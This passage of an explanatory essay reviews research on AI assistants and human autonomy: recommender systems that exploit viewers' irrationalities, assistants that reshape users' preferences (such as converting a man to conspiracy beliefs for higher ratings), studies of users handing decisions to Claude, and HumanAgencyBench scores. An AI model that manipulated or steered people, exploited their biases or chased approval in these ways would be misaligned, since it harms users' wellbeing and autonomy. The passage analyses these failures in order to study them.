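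Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't require the system to guess what she wants, but the system still needs to know how she would behave under each goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this mapping from goals to behaviour a planner, and their theorem implies that her behaviour alone can't reveal it, so the system has to assume one. If it assumed that she could easily ignore the cigarettes on her desk, it would see no reason to lock them away. The formula also counts any lost option as a loss, although Kőszegi and Rabin's candy eater may be happier when no candy is available.

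Their paper is theoretical. They argue that a system with this objective would follow orders and accept correction. Their working hypothesis is that such a system would also be useful.

### Knowledge of bias serves other goals too

A company can use the same model of her biases to correct her mistakes or to profit from them. In Gorman and Armstrong (2022), *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a simulated recommender picks one video a day for each user from 1,000 new ones. Five features of each video matter to the user's preferences, such as its genre and storyline. Five others exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

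$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Only preferences count towards her reward for watching, which is 10 − 100Δ_R². Anything below zero means that she would have been better off doing something else.

Suppose one video, with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.8, would give her a reward of 5, but she would finish it only 43% of the time. Another, with 0.13 for both, would leave her 3 worse off, but she would finish it 77% of the time. A system that chooses videos by how often she finishes them would pick the second.

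| System | Videos watched to the end | Average reward to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities, and maximises viewing | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Picks the video that best fits her preferences | About 46% | About +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong also simulated systems that started with partial information about users and learned the rest from what they watched. A system given only users' irrationalities did the most harm at first, then less as it learned what users liked. A system given only their preferences offered better videos at first but got worse as it learned their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases and then infer values from behaviour.

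Both systems had full knowledge of the user's preferences, so the table shows only that the harm came from the first system's goal of maximising viewing. The size of the harm also depends on a formula that the authors chose. But anyone who subtracts biases to find out what people want must first model those biases, and that model would be just as useful to a company that earns money when people finish videos.

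### Systems that change what people want

Steering can also change the preferences that a system is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides her current choice, but with her earlier permission. Mill's remarks on contracts suggest that she should be free to change her mind.

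Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. She then eats fast food without guilt and approves of the result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

In a simpler example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and rates an exposure at −100. After one exposure he becomes a believer and rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total after three exposures is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. By this measure, converting him is the best policy over any period of three steps or more.

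Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find a weakness in each. If only the person's final rating counts, the system has an incentive to change his preferences, even when it plans just one step ahead. If only his initial rating counts, the system may lock in views he would have outgrown. A third approach picks a single set of preferences as the right one, and correcting for cognitive biases is one version of it. This requires a normative choice, and it can still lead a system to push the person away from the preferences it picked. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would encourage him to become a poet, but he would hate being one.

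The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues consider allows an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. They don't conclude that assistance is hopeless, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

This makes her later approval a poor test of the override rule. A system might overrule her, spend the next month persuading her that salad was the right choice, and then count the override as a success. Its estimate of p would then be higher at the next dinner. To avoid this, developers would have to compare her with similar people the system had not influenced.

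### Users who hand over the decision

In the cases above, a system disagrees with a person who has made up her mind. Evidence from deployed assistants suggests that people also hand decisions over to the system. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on whether they could distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. On a four-level scale, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rating.

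Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

The assistant rarely had to pressure users, who asked what they should do and whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answers. Users most often delegated action by having the assistant write a complete message to a partner or relative, which they appeared to send unchanged. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some of them came back to say they regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me".

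These users complicate the competence standard. By that standard, an adult who asks for a script and knows where it came from has made a valid choice, and an assistant that writes it is respecting that choice. The researchers count her action as a failure only because she later disowned it. This uses regret as a normative assumption, as Armstrong proposed, and it misses many cases. Most users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't detect regret that a user never mentioned to the assistant. They think their figures are probably a lower bound.

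Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds more often than average. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values. A developer who treated every thumbs up as a preference would therefore reward some of the conversations that mislead people most. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

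To see whether training passes this on, the researchers tested a model trained on human preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke the problem. They picked the answer the model scored highest from up to 32 per prompt, and this didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. So this kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it didn't correct it on these prompts.

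### What assistants do when asked to decide

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support a person's control over her own life. One language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the models' answers, starting from ten and deducting points. Four of the behaviours correspond to the responses discussed here.

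| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% | 62–81% for the four latest models, under 10% for 12 older ones |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim among many true ones | 39.6% | xAI's models highest, at 50.6% |
| Leaving an important decision to the user | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says she will act on it | 39.2% | Anthropic's 59.5%, xAI's 17.8% |
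| Avoiding value manipulation | States an unusual value and asks for help acting on it | 42.1% | Meta's 56.2%, Anthropic's 25.1% |

The newest models in the test were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, all from 2025, so the scores don't describe current assistants. Each test was also a single message in English. In a separate check, 468 people scored 900 of the answers. The scoring model's results matched their average score only moderately well, but better than their individual scores matched one another.

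The low score for misinformation is the most worrying because, under all four benchmarks, a system may warn someone about a false belief. The typical answer neither repeated nor mentioned the false claim. Such an answer would have helped the man on the bridge with his journey without mentioning the bridge.

A model's low score on important decisions is easier to defend. The typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Mill allows anyone to give advice, and an adult who asks for a recommendation has some claim to one. Sturgeon and colleagues took points off because they assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for major decisions after one message. They also warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

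The test of unusual values is the most relevant to the disagreement between expected utility and competence. A user might say that she cares a great deal about palindromes and would give up money for them. Expected utility theory allows this preference, and the competence standard respects her choice. A model loses points if it nudges her back towards the money. Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave major decisions to the user, yet they scored lowest on this test. A developer who checked only whether a model refuses to decide for people would miss how often it steers them.
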